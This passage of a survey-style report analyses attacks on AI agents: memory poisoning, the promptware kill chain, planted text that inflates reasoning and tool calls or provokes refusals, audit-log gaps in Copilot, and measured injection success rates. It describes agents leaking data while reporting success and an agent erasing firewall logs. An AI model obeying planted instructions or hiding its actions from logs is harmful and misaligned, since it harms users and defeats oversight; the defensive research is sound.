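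After Cisco reported the problem, Anthropic stopped placing user memories in the system prompt in version 2.1.50. Anthropic also told Cisco that it considers the user of the machine fully trusted, including scripts that run under the user's account, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. Its position is a reasonable objection to treating MemoryTrap purely as a prompt-injection flaw, because the attacker first had to run code on the victim's computer. Someone who can do that could steal files without involving the agent, but memory also let the attacker keep influencing advice in projects unrelated to the package. A Cisco researcher makes this argument in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, which treats memory files and settings as part of the agent's trusted operating environment.

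According to Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), MemoryTrap shows that a poisoned memory can spread across sessions, users and subagents (agents that a main agent starts for part of a job). Cisco's own account shows the poisoned memory persisting across sessions and projects for one user. It mentions teammates only as people to whom insecure practices could spread. Wider spread is plausible where several users or agents share a memory, but MemoryTrap is not evidence of how often this happens.

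Later work found that an attacker does not need to run code to reach an agent's memory. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026), the attackers placed instructions in otherwise harmless external content and relied on the agent to save them. On average, this worked in 73.7 per cent of attempts on OpenClaw and 66.9 per cent on Claude Code. A defensive prompt substantially reduced the number of instructions the agents saved, but gave little protection once an instruction was in memory. Cleaning up after an attack therefore requires finding and deleting the saved text as well as blocking its source.

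Checking notes before the agent saves them has limits too. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that existing defences of this kind become much weaker when the attack is more complex than a single false note. Two notes may be harmful only in combination, or a note may have no effect until a particular situation arises, so a filter that checks each note as it arrives may find nothing suspicious. Saving less would reduce the exposure, but *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that agents' readiness to save and retrieve notes helps them with long tasks as well as making them vulnerable.

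### The seven stages of promptware

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Nassi, Schneier and Brodt, January 2026) argues that attacks on language-model applications increasingly resemble malware campaigns, which proceed through several stages. The term "kill chain" comes from security models of such campaigns. An expanded version by Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) defines promptware as prompts that behave like malware by exploiting an application's model. It sorts 36 incidents and studies, from February 2023 to January 2026, into seven stages. The counts below come from its list of individual cases.

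| Stage | What the attacker achieves | Cases, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Gets instructions into the context window | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | Gets the model past its training or rules | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | Uses the model to find out what the application can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | Keeps the instructions available for later use | 17 |
| Command and control | Changes the instructions remotely during the attack | 2 |
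| Lateral movement | Reaches other agents, applications or users | 11 |
| Actions on objective | Steals data, spends money or causes other harm | 36 |

Attackers may skip or combine stages, and no case included more than five. By this list, 22 cases had four or more stages, although the abstract gives at least 21. None of the three cases from 2023 had that many, but seven of twelve did in 2024 and fifteen of twenty-one did after that. Most of the change therefore came between 2023 and 2024, when products were gaining memory and more tools. The later rise, from 58 to 71 per cent, is small given how few cases there are.

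These counts are also a poor measure of what criminals do. Brodt and colleagues chose prominent examples, many of them researchers' demonstrations, so a longer chain may reflect a more ambitious researcher. The 17 cases counted as persistent are also very different from each other. In nine, the hostile text stayed in a source such as an email or shared document and took effect only if the application retrieved it again. In six, it reached memory or settings that the application loaded regardless of the user's request, which is closer to what happened in MemoryTrap. The other two involved a code repository and a single continuing session.

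In a Lawfare article of the same name, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) recommend assuming that attackers will gain initial access and trying to stop them at a later stage. Counting an attack's stages helps show where defenders could intervene, but not how severe the attack is. One attack on Notion AI, an assistant for workplace documents, needed only three stages to leak personnel data. Protecting the assistant's memory would have made no difference, because the attack didn't use it.

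## Making an agent slow, costly or unusable

An attacker can harm the traveller by planting text that keeps her assistant busy until the cheap flights have sold out, or that makes it stop halfway through. These attacks deny her the use of the assistant, a loss of availability, without stealing her email or misdirecting a payment. At each turn of the loop, the model's output determines how long it reasons, whether it calls another tool and when it finishes, and text in the context window can influence all three.

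### Who bears the loss

The operator pays for the model's work, usually by the token. The services the agent calls spend computing power on its requests, and the user waits for a result. The traveller is both operator and user, but in most commercial products these are different parties with different losses. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) points out that products such as ChatGPT are free or charge a flat subscription, so the company behind the product pays for the extra work. The user may notice only a slower answer.

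A user can also be the attacker. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) considers a customer who pays a fixed fee for business software and gets the software's agent to use more resources than the fee covers.

These attacks can also harm other users. If the operator has a monthly budget or a limit on requests per minute, one hostile task can use it up, and everyone else's tasks then wait or fail. On shared hardware, an attack can also take up memory that other people's requests need. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, ran 25 queries at a time on their own machines, and their attack filled between 35 and 74 per cent of the memory that holds the text a model is working on.

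### Extra reasoning and extra calls

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Providers charge for the tokens in this reasoning, though they often hide it from the user. Kumar and colleagues planted text in the documentation, code or skill files of 90 small programming projects, then compared how many tokens three coding agents used on these projects and on 90 clean ones. Skill files had the largest effect. The average number of reasoning tokens rose from 722 to 9,175 in OpenCode, from 186 to 795 in Codex and from 225 to 622 in Claude Code. The finished programs still passed all their tests, so the test results would not have alerted a developer to the attack.

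Newer models were no more resistant than older ones. On a set of factual questions, GPT-5 used about 3,600 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 2,180 for the older o3-mini. Claude Fable 5 used 3,900, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. Yet Fable 5 had the lowest attack success rate in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests of poisoned tool descriptions, so a model that resists harmful instructions may still be vulnerable to text that only makes it reason for longer.

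An attacker who controls a tool server can make an agent perform extra tool calls as well as extra reasoning. Zhou and colleagues tested six models in a simulated agent on 464 queries that each originally needed one tool. The attack multiplied output tokens by between 66 and 658, depending on the model and the benchmark. The largest ratio, for Mistral Large, was so high largely because the model started from only 87 tokens per query, which rose to 57,255. At an illustrative price of 10 dollars per million output tokens, the cost per query would rise from less than a tenth of a cent to 57 cents. That increase would hardly matter to one user, but it would to a company that handles a million queries.

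In tests by Yu and colleagues, an agent running Qwen3.8-27B normally made five tool calls on one office task. Under attack, it made 200 in all three repetitions and stopped only because it had reached the test's limit. Claude Sonnet 5 went from five to 26 on the same task. In a different benchmark, however, Sonnet 5 had the worst result of the four models, with requests to outside services rising from 29 to about 2,700. In a third benchmark, which measured time, tasks that normally took 22 to 30 seconds took between five and a half minutes and 20 minutes, the longest the test permitted. The researchers selected the tasks and kept the attacks that worked best, so these figures show severe cases rather than typical ones.

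### What a budget per task would cap

Cost can grow faster than the number of calls, because the harness sends the earlier results to the model again each time. Suppose the first call contains $P$ tokens, each result adds $T$ tokens, and the model writes $O$ tokens per call. With prices $r_{\text{in}}$ and $r_{\text{out}}$ per token, a task of $N$ calls costs

$$\text{Cost} = r_{\text{in}}\left(N P + \frac{N(N-1)}{2}\,T\right) + r_{\text{out}}\,N O$$

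The input part comes from *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). Suppose the travel assistant starts with 5,000 tokens, adds 1,000 with each result and writes 300 per call, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

| Task | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest booking | 10 | 95,000 | 3,000 | $0.33 |
| Under attack, no limit | 100 | 5,450,000 | 30,000 | $16.80 |
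| Under attack, budget of $1 | 20 | 290,000 | 6,000 | $0.96 |

Ten times as many calls cost about 51 times as much. A budget of $1 stops the task after 20 calls if the harness estimates the cost of each call before making it. If it checks the cost only after each call, it makes a 21st call and spends $1.04. Either way, the attacker has nearly tripled the cost of the task, and the traveller has no booking. The budget also doesn't limit the number of tasks. A company that runs a thousand a day could still lose $960, so it also needs a daily limit, which an attacker can try to exhaust.

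Real bills grow more slowly than the formula predicts if the provider discounts repeated text or the harness trims old results. Zhang and colleagues measured the cost in 243 runs across six model families. In most runs, an attacker controlled what an already connected tool returned. They had list prices for 69 attacked sessions and nine honest ones, including a few from additional models. The attacked sessions cost 82 cents on average and $3.40 at most, and no honest session cost more than 2.5 cents.

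The honest sessions had a different task, so the gap does not reflect the attack alone. The study's figure of 14,293-fold amplification compares a session's total input with its first call, so any long session that starts from a short prompt will score highly. In a separate, more informative test, attacked and honest sessions both lasted exactly four turns. The attacks raised the cost by at most 31 per cent, and one version sometimes lowered it. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from making the agent run for more turns, which the operator can limit directly.

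### Floods, recursive tasks and work that outlives the request

The NSA's paper on MCP warns that MCP servers, especially those that act like agents, can fail under "prompt storms", malformed inputs or recursive task requests. It also describes attackers who exhaust a server with legitimate but overly complex tasks, delaying everything that depends on it. The NSA acknowledges that these techniques are not unique to MCP and gives no count of incidents. Its advice includes checking inputs for excessive size, limiting request rates and running tools within strict resource limits.

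Recursive tasks are dangerous because they multiply. If every task creates two more, ten further levels bring the total to 2,047 tasks. A limit of three further levels would keep the total to 15, but only if each agent passes on the current depth. Otherwise a remote agent treats the request as a new task and starts counting from zero.

Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri of Akamai, a web delivery and security company, raise a related concern in *The New MCP Specification*, written shortly before the final release of MCP's July 2026 version. That version supports long-running tasks. Creating one takes the client almost no effort but may use a lot of the server's processing power, memory or storage. A client can send one request and disconnect while the server continues the work. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reports that this abuse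 is called "hit-and-run".

Zavodchik and colleagues call it a "massive" route for denial of service, but they present no measurements or real cases, and Akamai sells protection for such servers. SecurityWeek adds that the exposure grows in the servers people build on the specification, not in the protocol itself. Any web service that accepts background jobs has a similar weakness. The researchers propose an ordinary remedy, a quota on each client's unfinished tasks, but the server must be able to identify its clients to enforce the quota, and many remote MCP servers require no authentication.

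An agent's traffic can overload a service even if nobody attacks the service directly. Akamai warns that agents' rapid, parallel tool calls can resemble a denial-of-service attack and run up costs quickly, and it recommends rate limits tied to identity. If a hostile review makes the travel assistant call the hotel server hundreds of times, the hotel company pays for the extra work and may block the assistant, so the traveller loses access because of requests she never wanted.

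### Refusals provoked by planted text

Planted text can also make an agent do too little. *Machine Against the RAG (2024)* showed that, in systems that answer questions from a collection of documents, an attacker could add a document designed to make the system refuse a particular question. The system would say that it had too little information or treat the answer as unsafe. Users notice a refusal but may miss a fluent, useless answer. *Beyond Explicit Refusals (2026)* reports planted documents that produced such answers more than 79 per cent of the time, with open refusals below 15 per cent.

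Anthropic had published a test phrase that made Claude stop with a refusal, so that developers could check how their software handled one. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that the model's reply then ended without any message, and records that the phrase had been used for denial of service in practice. *The Refusal String Attack (2026)* describes first-hand how this affected a scheduled agent. Someone put the phrase on a wiki discussion page that the agent read, and every session that fetched the page failed. The failure looked like a timeout or a bug, and finding the cause took twelve hours. The first clue was a series of usage-policy violations in the logs.

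A single retry would not necessarily have helped because, as *[Deprecated] Break LLM Workflows with Claude's Refusal Magic String* notes, the refusals continued for as long as the phrase stayed in the conversation history. The harness had to remove the text or start a new session, and a new session would also fail if it fetched the same page. Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026, but the patch covered only one phrase in one family of models. An agent that refuses dangerous requests can still mistake a harmless page for a dangerous request.

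### Why the load looks like honest work

If the traveller asks her assistant to compare 40 hotels, it will make many calls, fill its context window and run up a large bill. An attack can produce the same pattern. The NSA warns that deliberately complex tasks are hard to tell apart from legitimate heavy use, and the experiments support this. In tests by Yu and colleagues, each tool call returned accurate information and ended normally. Five scanners flagged none of the 22 hostile tools, and the most sensitive of four research detectors flagged six. Kumar and colleagues tried three guardrail products, and none flagged the planted text, which contained nothing they treat as harmful.

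Checking the final answer does not detect an attack that makes an agent do extra work but leaves the answer correct. Llama 3.3 completed 98.1 per cent of one benchmark's queries without an attack and 96.2 per cent under the attack by Zhou and colleagues, which made it overwork. A harness could check whether recent calls had produced anything new, but an assistant that is not under attack may also send the same query several times and get the same reply, for example while waiting for an airline to confirm a seat.

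### Limits that stop honest tasks

Operators often cannot identify the attack, so the usual defense is to limit the resources each task can use. Zhang and colleagues combined limits on the total text sent to the model, the growth of that text between calls, the number of calls, and spending. These limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks that the researchers replayed against them. Recorded attacks cannot adapt, but the researchers also built sequences designed to stay under one limit, and another limit caught each of those.

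The limits also stopped legitimate work. A fixed limit on consecutive tool calls interrupted all 60 workflows that needed eight to twelve steps. When the researchers applied the limit only if the stored text was also growing suspiciously, it interrupted none, although the spending limit still stopped seven. In another test, a fixed budget of ten cents cut off nine of 24 legitimate tasks after nine of their ten stages, so the operator paid for most of the work but the user got no result.

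A more flexible budget released up to 16 cents as the harness confirmed that the agent was making progress. The agent finished 22 of the 24 tasks under this budget, compared with 13 under the fixed one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the improvement may come from the larger sum. Releasing money as the agent progresses is still sensible, provided the evidence of progress comes from the harness, because a hostile tool can report false progress.

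A limit keeps the operator's costs from rising indefinitely, but an attacker can still prevent the agent from finishing its task by using up the allowance first. This is easier when the budget or time limit is tight, and a slow but legitimate hotel server might exceed a short time limit without any attack. The harness could pause at the limit, show the traveller what it has found so far and ask whether to continue, but this works only if she is there to answer.

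Removing text from the context window has a similar drawback. Kumar and colleagues filtered the retrieved material before the model read it. Against one version of the attack, this returned the amount of reasoning to normal, but accuracy fell to 30 per cent, half of what the model achieved with no attack and no filter. Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of handling old tool results on tasks that depended on them. Agents completed two of twelve tasks with each of two providers when the results were deleted, but ten with one provider and eleven with the other when ordinary software replaced the results with short summaries. A harness can therefore shrink what it sends without discarding what the task needs.

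Such safeguards are uncommon in public MCP code. An audit by Zhang and colleagues found at least one of the four kinds of limit in 17 of 95 randomly chosen server and transport repositories, and only one repository limited cost. The maintainers of MCP's Python software kit closed the researchers' report, saying that the host application decides what goes back to the model. The researchers agree that the limits belong in the host, so the audit is weak evidence of how many agents are protected. A server's developer can still limit the work the server accepts, but only the harness can track the cost of the whole task.

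## Finding out who caused an action

After an attack wastes the traveller's money or leaks her email, someone has to work out which principal, which text and which component led to it. Without this accountability, the traveller can't dispute a charge, and the operator can't find and remove the hostile text before it affects the next booking.

### What an ordinary log leaves out

Suppose a planted review leads the assistant to pay 420 euros for a non-refundable room. The payment company's log contains the time, the amount, the hotel's account and the traveller's valid credential. Every entry is accurate, and a booking made without the planted review would have left the same entries. The review reached the model through the browser tool, so the payment company never received it. An investigator with only this log would conclude that the traveller had chosen to buy the room.

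*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with agencies from four other countries, describes a hypothetical company whose procurement agent has broad access to finance systems. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments under the agent's trusted identity. The audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection. In another example, several agents share the work of approving a payment. Each agent logs only part of the process, and nobody can tell which one introduced an error.

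Agent developers usually log prompts and tool calls too, but these records are often inadequate. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a benchmark of failed multi-agent tasks on which the best of three early methods identified the step responsible for the failure in only 14.2 per cent of cases. It also cites a study that ran existing agent logs through an automatic monitor. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the monitor could not check rules that depended on earlier events.

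### What a sufficient record holds

For the hotel payment, an investigator would need at least the following:

| Part of the record | In the Lisbon booking | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Source of each piece of context | The review's address, the tool call that fetched it and a hash of its text | Whether a stranger's text was in the context window when the model proposed the payment |
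| Descriptor and card versions in force | Hashes of the booking tool's description and the flight agent's card | Whether either had changed since someone approved it |
| Proposed call and executed call | The payment the model requested and the one the harness ran | Whether the error arose in the model's choice or later |
| Permission decision | The rule that allowed the payment, and its version | Whether the policy was too loose |
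| Approval and what the approver saw | The traveller's click and the exact contents of the dialog | Whether she agreed to this payment or to an incomplete description of it |

Shah and Kathrotia propose writing such a record whenever the harness moves text, for example from a web page into the context window or from the window into memory. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness that makes separate entries for the permission decision, the start of a call and its end. If a call is refused, the harness records the decision and a cancellation, so the log distinguishes calls the model only proposed from calls that ran. A sample entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) links a tool call to the session, the agent's plan and the token that permitted it, and includes the policy version.

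The contents of the dialog matter because a user can confirm an action without seeing all of it. In the WhatsApp attack, the user confirmed the message, but the stolen text was past the visible edge of the dialog box. A log containing only "approved" would make the user look responsible for sending that text.

The harness has to write the record, because the model's own account of what it read or why it acted may be wrong. The agent should also be unable to change the record afterwards. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's examples, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

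Source labels need similar protection. A web page can contain text that imitates a label, and in the replay study a single planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. The harness can prevent this by attaching the label itself when a tool returns a result. The label must then survive every rewrite. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model kept a claim when merging notes but dropped the source's limits on its use. If the assistant's memory records only that a hotel is reliable, an investigator can trace a bad booking to that note but no further.

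Shah and Kathrotia tested their design on 240 multi-step runs with faults they had introduced. They used its records to locate root causes and find violations that logs of tool calls alone had missed. These results show that the extra fields are useful, but real attackers choose their own methods. An attacker might steer the agent onto an unlogged route or flood the harness with events, and the paper leaves both problems open.

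### Logging in MCP

MCP requires much less than this. The NSA criticises the specification for giving only basic guidance on logging and leaving developers to decide what a full audit needs. As a result, many implementations keep no log or record only minimal operational details. The agency recommends logging every tool and model call with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. It also wants investigators to be able to follow a sequence of actions across sessions. Because MCP lets developers decide whether to link a session to an identity, even a detailed log may not show whose request the server was handling.

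The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardized the names of the fields that carry a trace identifier, a label that stays with a request as it passes from one program to the next. A developer can use this identifier to follow a tool call from the harness through the MCP server to any service the server contacts. The revision also lets a server ask the user a question only while it is handling a request from her client, so every such question traces back to something she or her agent started.

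At the same time, the maintainers deprecated MCP's own logging feature and directed developers to OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting records from running software. This may produce better logs, but developers still decide what to put in them. A trace identifier would link the hotel server's records to the assistant's, but it would not preserve the tool description the model read. A dishonest server operator could also leave steps out of the logs, so the traveller's harness needs its own copy of everything it received.

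### Files that Copilot read without an audit entry

A log can also lack entries that its owner was promised. In July 2025, a researcher at the security company Pistachio found that Microsoft 365 Copilot could return information from a file without creating the audit entry that normally shows it opened the file on the user's behalf. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, a user could cause the omission deliberately, but it also happened by chance, which is how the researcher noticed it. An employee could therefore have collected documents before joining a competitor without leaving a record.

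The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* names the researcher as Zack Korman and dates the fix to 17 August 2025. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and applied the fix automatically. It assigned no CVE number and told Korman it did not plan to notify customers. Korman objected that some organisations rely on these logs to meet legal requirements or as evidence in lawsuits. This is a strong objection because customers who had nothing to install still needed to know that their earlier logs might be incomplete. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) classifies the flaw as an incident because it undermined organisations' ability to detect unauthorised access. Pistachio does not estimate how many entries were missing.

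Within weeks, researchers at the monitoring company Datadog found a separate logging gap in Copilot Studio. Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, reports that the audit log omitted four kinds of change to an agent, including removing its login requirement and turning off the logging of its conversations. Microsoft had fixed all four by early October 2025, but in November Datadog found that two were no longer logged reliably. In March 2026, Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the problem. Organisations that depend on such a log should therefore make test changes periodically and check that the entries appear.

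### Signatures and tamper-evident records

An investigator also needs to know that nobody has forged or altered the entries. In *Authenticated Workflows*, Rajagopalan and Rao propose giving every agent and tool its own cryptographic keys. A caller signs each request, including its arguments and the policy that governs it:

$$\text{mac} = \text{Sign}(K,\ \text{args} \parallel \text{policy})$$

Here $K$ is the caller's key and $\parallel$ means joining two pieces of data. The receiver checks the signature and then applies the policy before it runs anything. It also signs the result, so the hotel company could not later deny confirming a room, and the assistant's operator could not deny requesting it.

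The log is a hash chain. Each entry's code depends on the one before:

$$h_i = \text{Hash}(h_{i-1} \parallel \text{state}_i \parallel n_i)$$

In this formula, $\text{state}_i$ is the content of entry $i$ and $n_i$ is its sequence number. If someone deletes entry 40, which records the hotel review, entry 41 no longer matches what comes before it. Speed is a poor reason to omit these calculations, since signing takes about 0.1 milliseconds, checking a signature slightly less, and updating the chain under 0.015 milliseconds.

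The guarantees assume that the cryptography is sound, that the central services holding keys, policies and logs are trustworthy, and that the code checking each request runs correctly and applications cannot bypass it. The second assumption is the hardest to accept in a dispute, because the company that operates the assistant may also control the log. Someone with full control of a hash chain can change an entry and recalculate all the later codes. An outside party that regularly received the latest code could detect the change.

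Stolen keys also make it harder to find out who caused an action. Rajagopalan and Rao assume that attackers may obtain private keys, but they prove that a principal cannot deny a signed action by assuming that only the principal has the key. A thief's signature would look the same as the owner's. Keys that expire with each session limit how long a thief can use them, but they do not help an investigator identify requests forged before the key expires.

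The paper reports that the system stopped every attack in 174 test cases and blocked no legitimate operation. The cases were 18 attack variants repeated across different frameworks and settings. The tests measured whether the system blocked attacks, but not whether an investigator could use its logs to find a cause.

### Why a valid signature does not explain the action

A signed record proves what each component sent, but not why the model sent a request. In the hotel example, every signature would be genuine. The browser tool would have signed the page it returned, the assistant the payment request, and the hotel the receipt. Rajagopalan and Rao describe a similar case in which a poisoned document leads a model to request a file of credentials. The request has a valid signature, and only the policy stops it.

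As with a biased recommendation, an investigator has to compare the model's choices with and without the review. Let $x$ be the review, $a$ the booking and $C_t \setminus x$ the context window with the review removed. The review's influence is the difference

$$\Delta(x) = \pi_\theta(a \mid C_t) - \pi_\theta(a \mid C_t \setminus x)$$

If removing the review cuts the chance of booking that hotel from 90 to 10 per cent, the review was probably decisive. A fall to only 85 per cent suggests that the assistant would have booked it anyway. A good log supplies $C_t$ and $a$, but the investigator has to estimate the two probabilities by running the same model many times, and the provider may have withdrawn that model by then.

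The comparison can also miss a cause. If two planted reviews recommend the same hotel and either would have been enough, removing only one won't change the assistant's choice. A review that influenced the assistant's third step may also have shaped search results that are still in its context window at the ninth. The investigator would therefore have to remove the review where it first entered and rerun every later step, using saved copies of the pages because the live ones may have changed.

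This limits what people should infer from a signed log when they assign blame. A bank might treat the traveller's signed payment as proof that she consented, although she never knew about the review and a key issued to her session produced the signature automatically. The log would be strong evidence that her assistant made the payment but much weaker evidence that she wanted it.

### Delegation and shared credentials

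Attribution gets harder when the assistant passes work to other agents. The flight agent may ask a fare-comparison agent for prices, and that agent may start others. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that operators cannot always see these chains. It recommends giving each agent its own identity and keys, setting an expiry time on every delegation, and recording who granted what to whom.

Shared credentials defeat such a record. If three agents use one API key, the service they call sees a single caller, and its log cannot distinguish them. Rajagopalan and Rao carry the user's identity along with the agent's, so that a log entry might read "Alice via Claude accessed file". For longer chains, they use signed delegation tokens that name both parties, the permitted scope and the expiry time. The scope is

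$$S = G \cap D$$

where $G$ is what the delegating agent grants and $D$ is what the receiving agent is already allowed to do. If the assistant lets the flight agent search and book, but the flight agent has permission only to search, the token permits only searching. An investigator can follow the tokens back to the traveller. They would not reveal that the flight agent had changed the travel date before passing the task on, so the record must include the messages too.

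MCP does not yet have a standard way to find out who caused an action. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) explains that MCP's authorisation system expects a person to approve access in a browser. Many callers are now agents that act for an absent user or hand narrower authority to other agents. The Model Context Protocol roadmap, updated in November 2026, acknowledges that existing servers rely on pasted API keys and long-lived tokens.

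The maintainers plan to let agents reach servers under their own identity or one that a user has delegated to them. They also want to promote the Demonstrating Proof of Possession standard, which requires a caller to prove that it holds a particular key, so that a stolen token alone does not give access. They are discussing a way for servers to tell whether a person is present. The working group on agent identity was still forming in November, and the next release, due on 30 March 2027, may not include all of this work.

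### The cost to privacy

A log detailed enough to explain the hotel booking would contain much of what the traveller wanted to protect. The assistant read her inbox to find the conference invitation, and the flight booking included her passport details. A full log would hold a second copy of the emails and passport details, perhaps for years, where support staff and investigators can search them. An attacker who could not get the assistant to reveal the emails might steal the log instead. Jin and colleagues advise protecting such logs as sensitive data.

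Recording less can leave out evidence that investigators need. The NSA's advice to log exact parameters is sensible for finding an altered payee, but for a flight booking those parameters may include a passport number. Shah and Kathrotia suggest splitting the record. The main log would hold keyed hashes of fixed identifiers, and a separate store, encrypted or with restricted access, would hold any full text that reviewers need. The secret key prevents anyone without it from recovering a passport number by hashing every possible number and looking for a match, which an ordinary hash would allow.

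A hash can confirm that a page is the one the assistant read only if the investigator still has the page, so it is of little use if the hotel has deleted the review and nobody kept its text. For the travel assistant, a reasonable compromise would be to keep the full context behind payments and outgoing messages until the period for disputing a charge ends, and to keep only hashes for routine searches. The operator would then lose some evidence about attacks that begin with a search and cause harm much later.

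Memory makes it harder to set a time limit. Shah and Kathrotia argue that the harness must keep any conversation that contributed to a saved note for as long as the note exists, because otherwise nobody could trace the note to its source. If the assistant remembers for five years that the traveller prefers aisle seats, it would have to keep the conversation in which she mentioned it, along with anything else she wrote in the same message. She could avoid this by deleting both the note and the conversation.

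## How often attacks succeed, and what training and filters change

A log can help the traveller find out why one booking went wrong, but before she connects her inbox, she will want to know how often such attacks work and how much the model's developer has done to make them rarer. Researchers estimate this by repeatedly attacking agents in a sandbox.

### How a test is built

A test case starts with a legitimate task that the agent can finish, such as writing a report from a folder of files. The tester plants an instruction in something the agent is likely to read. After the run, software checks whether the attacker got what they wanted and, separately, whether the user did. The attack success rate is the share of runs in which the attacker succeeded.

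The second check is necessary because an agent that does nothing will resist every attack. In a test with planted reviews, a travel assistant that refused to open any review would have an attack success rate of zero, but it would be useless for choosing a hotel.

AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024) was an early environment for testing attacks and defences together. Later test suites still cite it, but its original scores are now mainly of historical interest because developers have replaced the models of that period.

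In one case from AgentS4D, the suite of office tasks by Zhou and colleagues, the user asks the agent for a manual. The tester adds a memo that falsely claims authority from the personnel department, along with a table of personal data. The run counts as unsafe if that data appears in the manual or reaches the test's own mail service. A separate check determines whether the agent produced the manual. The agent never sees either check, and all the passwords and personal data are fake.

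How often an attack succeeds depends on its wording, the channel, the model, the harness and the number of attempts, so a test that changes several of these at once can't show which one mattered. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents a method, from a study of 14 models, that isolates variables and uses an adaptive attacker.

### Results from AgentS4D

Zhou and colleagues built 328 cases from 76 office tasks and ran each case once on every combination of four harnesses and five models, for a total of 6,560 runs in July 2026. They added no defences of their own. Software handled the harnesses' permission prompts, so no person could reject a suspicious request.

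The agents did something unsafe in 4,461 runs, or 68.0 per cent. In 97.4 per cent of those runs they also finished the user's task, so a user who judged the agent by its report would usually have noticed nothing.

The table gives two rates for each channel. The first covers all runs. The second leaves out runs without a clear verdict, and safe runs with no sign that the agent read the hostile text or defended itself against it.

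| Where the hostile text was | Cases | Unsafe, all runs | Unsafe, after those exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | 37 | 88.1% | 91.8% |
| Skill | 52 | 75.9% | 86.5% |
| User's message | 55 | 73.2% | 76.5% |
| Web page | 69 | 63.0% | 78.3% |
| Uploaded file | 85 | 59.4% | 64.5% |
| MCP or similar tool service | 30 | 55.8% | 62.3% |

The two rates differ most for web pages, mainly because agents often finished the task without opening the malicious page. A note in memory or a line in the user's message is more likely to reach the model.

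Memory appears most dangerous in the table, but the channels are hard to rank because their cases come from different tasks and aim at different harms. The memory cases come from only 15 tasks. Zhou and colleagues tried to correct for these differences by comparing cases that had the same task, target harm and style of manipulation but used different channels, and report an average gap of 40.6 percentage points between channels.

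The 40.6-point average gap between channels is weaker evidence of a channel effect than it appears. Each comparison used one run per channel for a given model and harness, so its gap could only be 0 or 100 points, and the average means that the verdicts differed in 260 of 640 comparisons. If the channel made no difference and each run had an independent 68 per cent chance of being unsafe, the verdicts would still differ about 44 per cent of the time ($2 \times 0.68 \times 0.32$). Some individual contrasts are more persuasive. In five matched comparisons between skills and web pages, agents behaved unsafely in 73 per cent of runs with a hostile skill and 32 per cent with a hostile page, although these comparisons came from only two tasks.

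The next table gives the share of all runs that were unsafe for each combination of model and harness.

| Harness | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | MiniMax-M3 | Qwen3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 64.6% | 79.3% | 89.6% | 59.8% | 51.2% |
| OpenClaw | 65.5% | 83.2% | 77.4% | 58.2% | 46.3% |
| Claude Code | 66.5% | 79.3% | 76.5% | 61.6% | 46.3% |
| Codex | 66.5% | 81.1% | 89.9% | 65.9% | 51.2% |

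Most of the variation is between models. GPT-5.5 did almost equally badly in all four harnesses, and because each case was run only once, differences of two or three points could easily be chance. Only DeepSeek-V4-Pro varied much between harnesses, with a 13-point gap between Claude Code and Codex. Zhou and colleagues conclude that testers should evaluate the model and harness together. That is sensible, but someone choosing a system from this table would do better to start with the model. Shaikh and Montaruli found much the same for poisoned tool descriptions.

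An agent could complete a run safely without spotting the attack. Only 356 of the 1,971 safe runs contained evidence that the agent had recognised a risk and acted on it. In another 1,072, the agent encountered the hostile text and carried on without doing anything unsafe, and in the remaining 543 it may never have read the text. The figure of 356 is approximate because DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the five models tested, classified those runs.

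These rates are for attack text that Zhou and colleagues tailored to each task and used against agents with no added protection. Some cases also require little harm for an attack to count as successful. In one, the run counts as unsafe if the agent copies a restricted staff list into the report. An attacker with a more destructive aim might succeed less often.

### What system cards report

Developers publish their own results in system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 with a system card that includes tests of prompt injection in coding, tool use, computer use and browsing. These results are one version old, because Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

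One of these tests is a fixed benchmark of indirect injections from the security company Gray Swan, which runs public competitions to hijack leading models. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks from these competitions that had worked on several models. They cover 37 scenarios in which the attacker wants an irreversible result, such as data theft or a payment. An attacker had a 0.1 per cent chance of success against Fable 5.1 with one attempt, 0.7 per cent with ten and 1.0 per cent with fifteen. Most successes came when the model operated a computer through its screen, where the success rate after fifteen attempts was 4.1 per cent.

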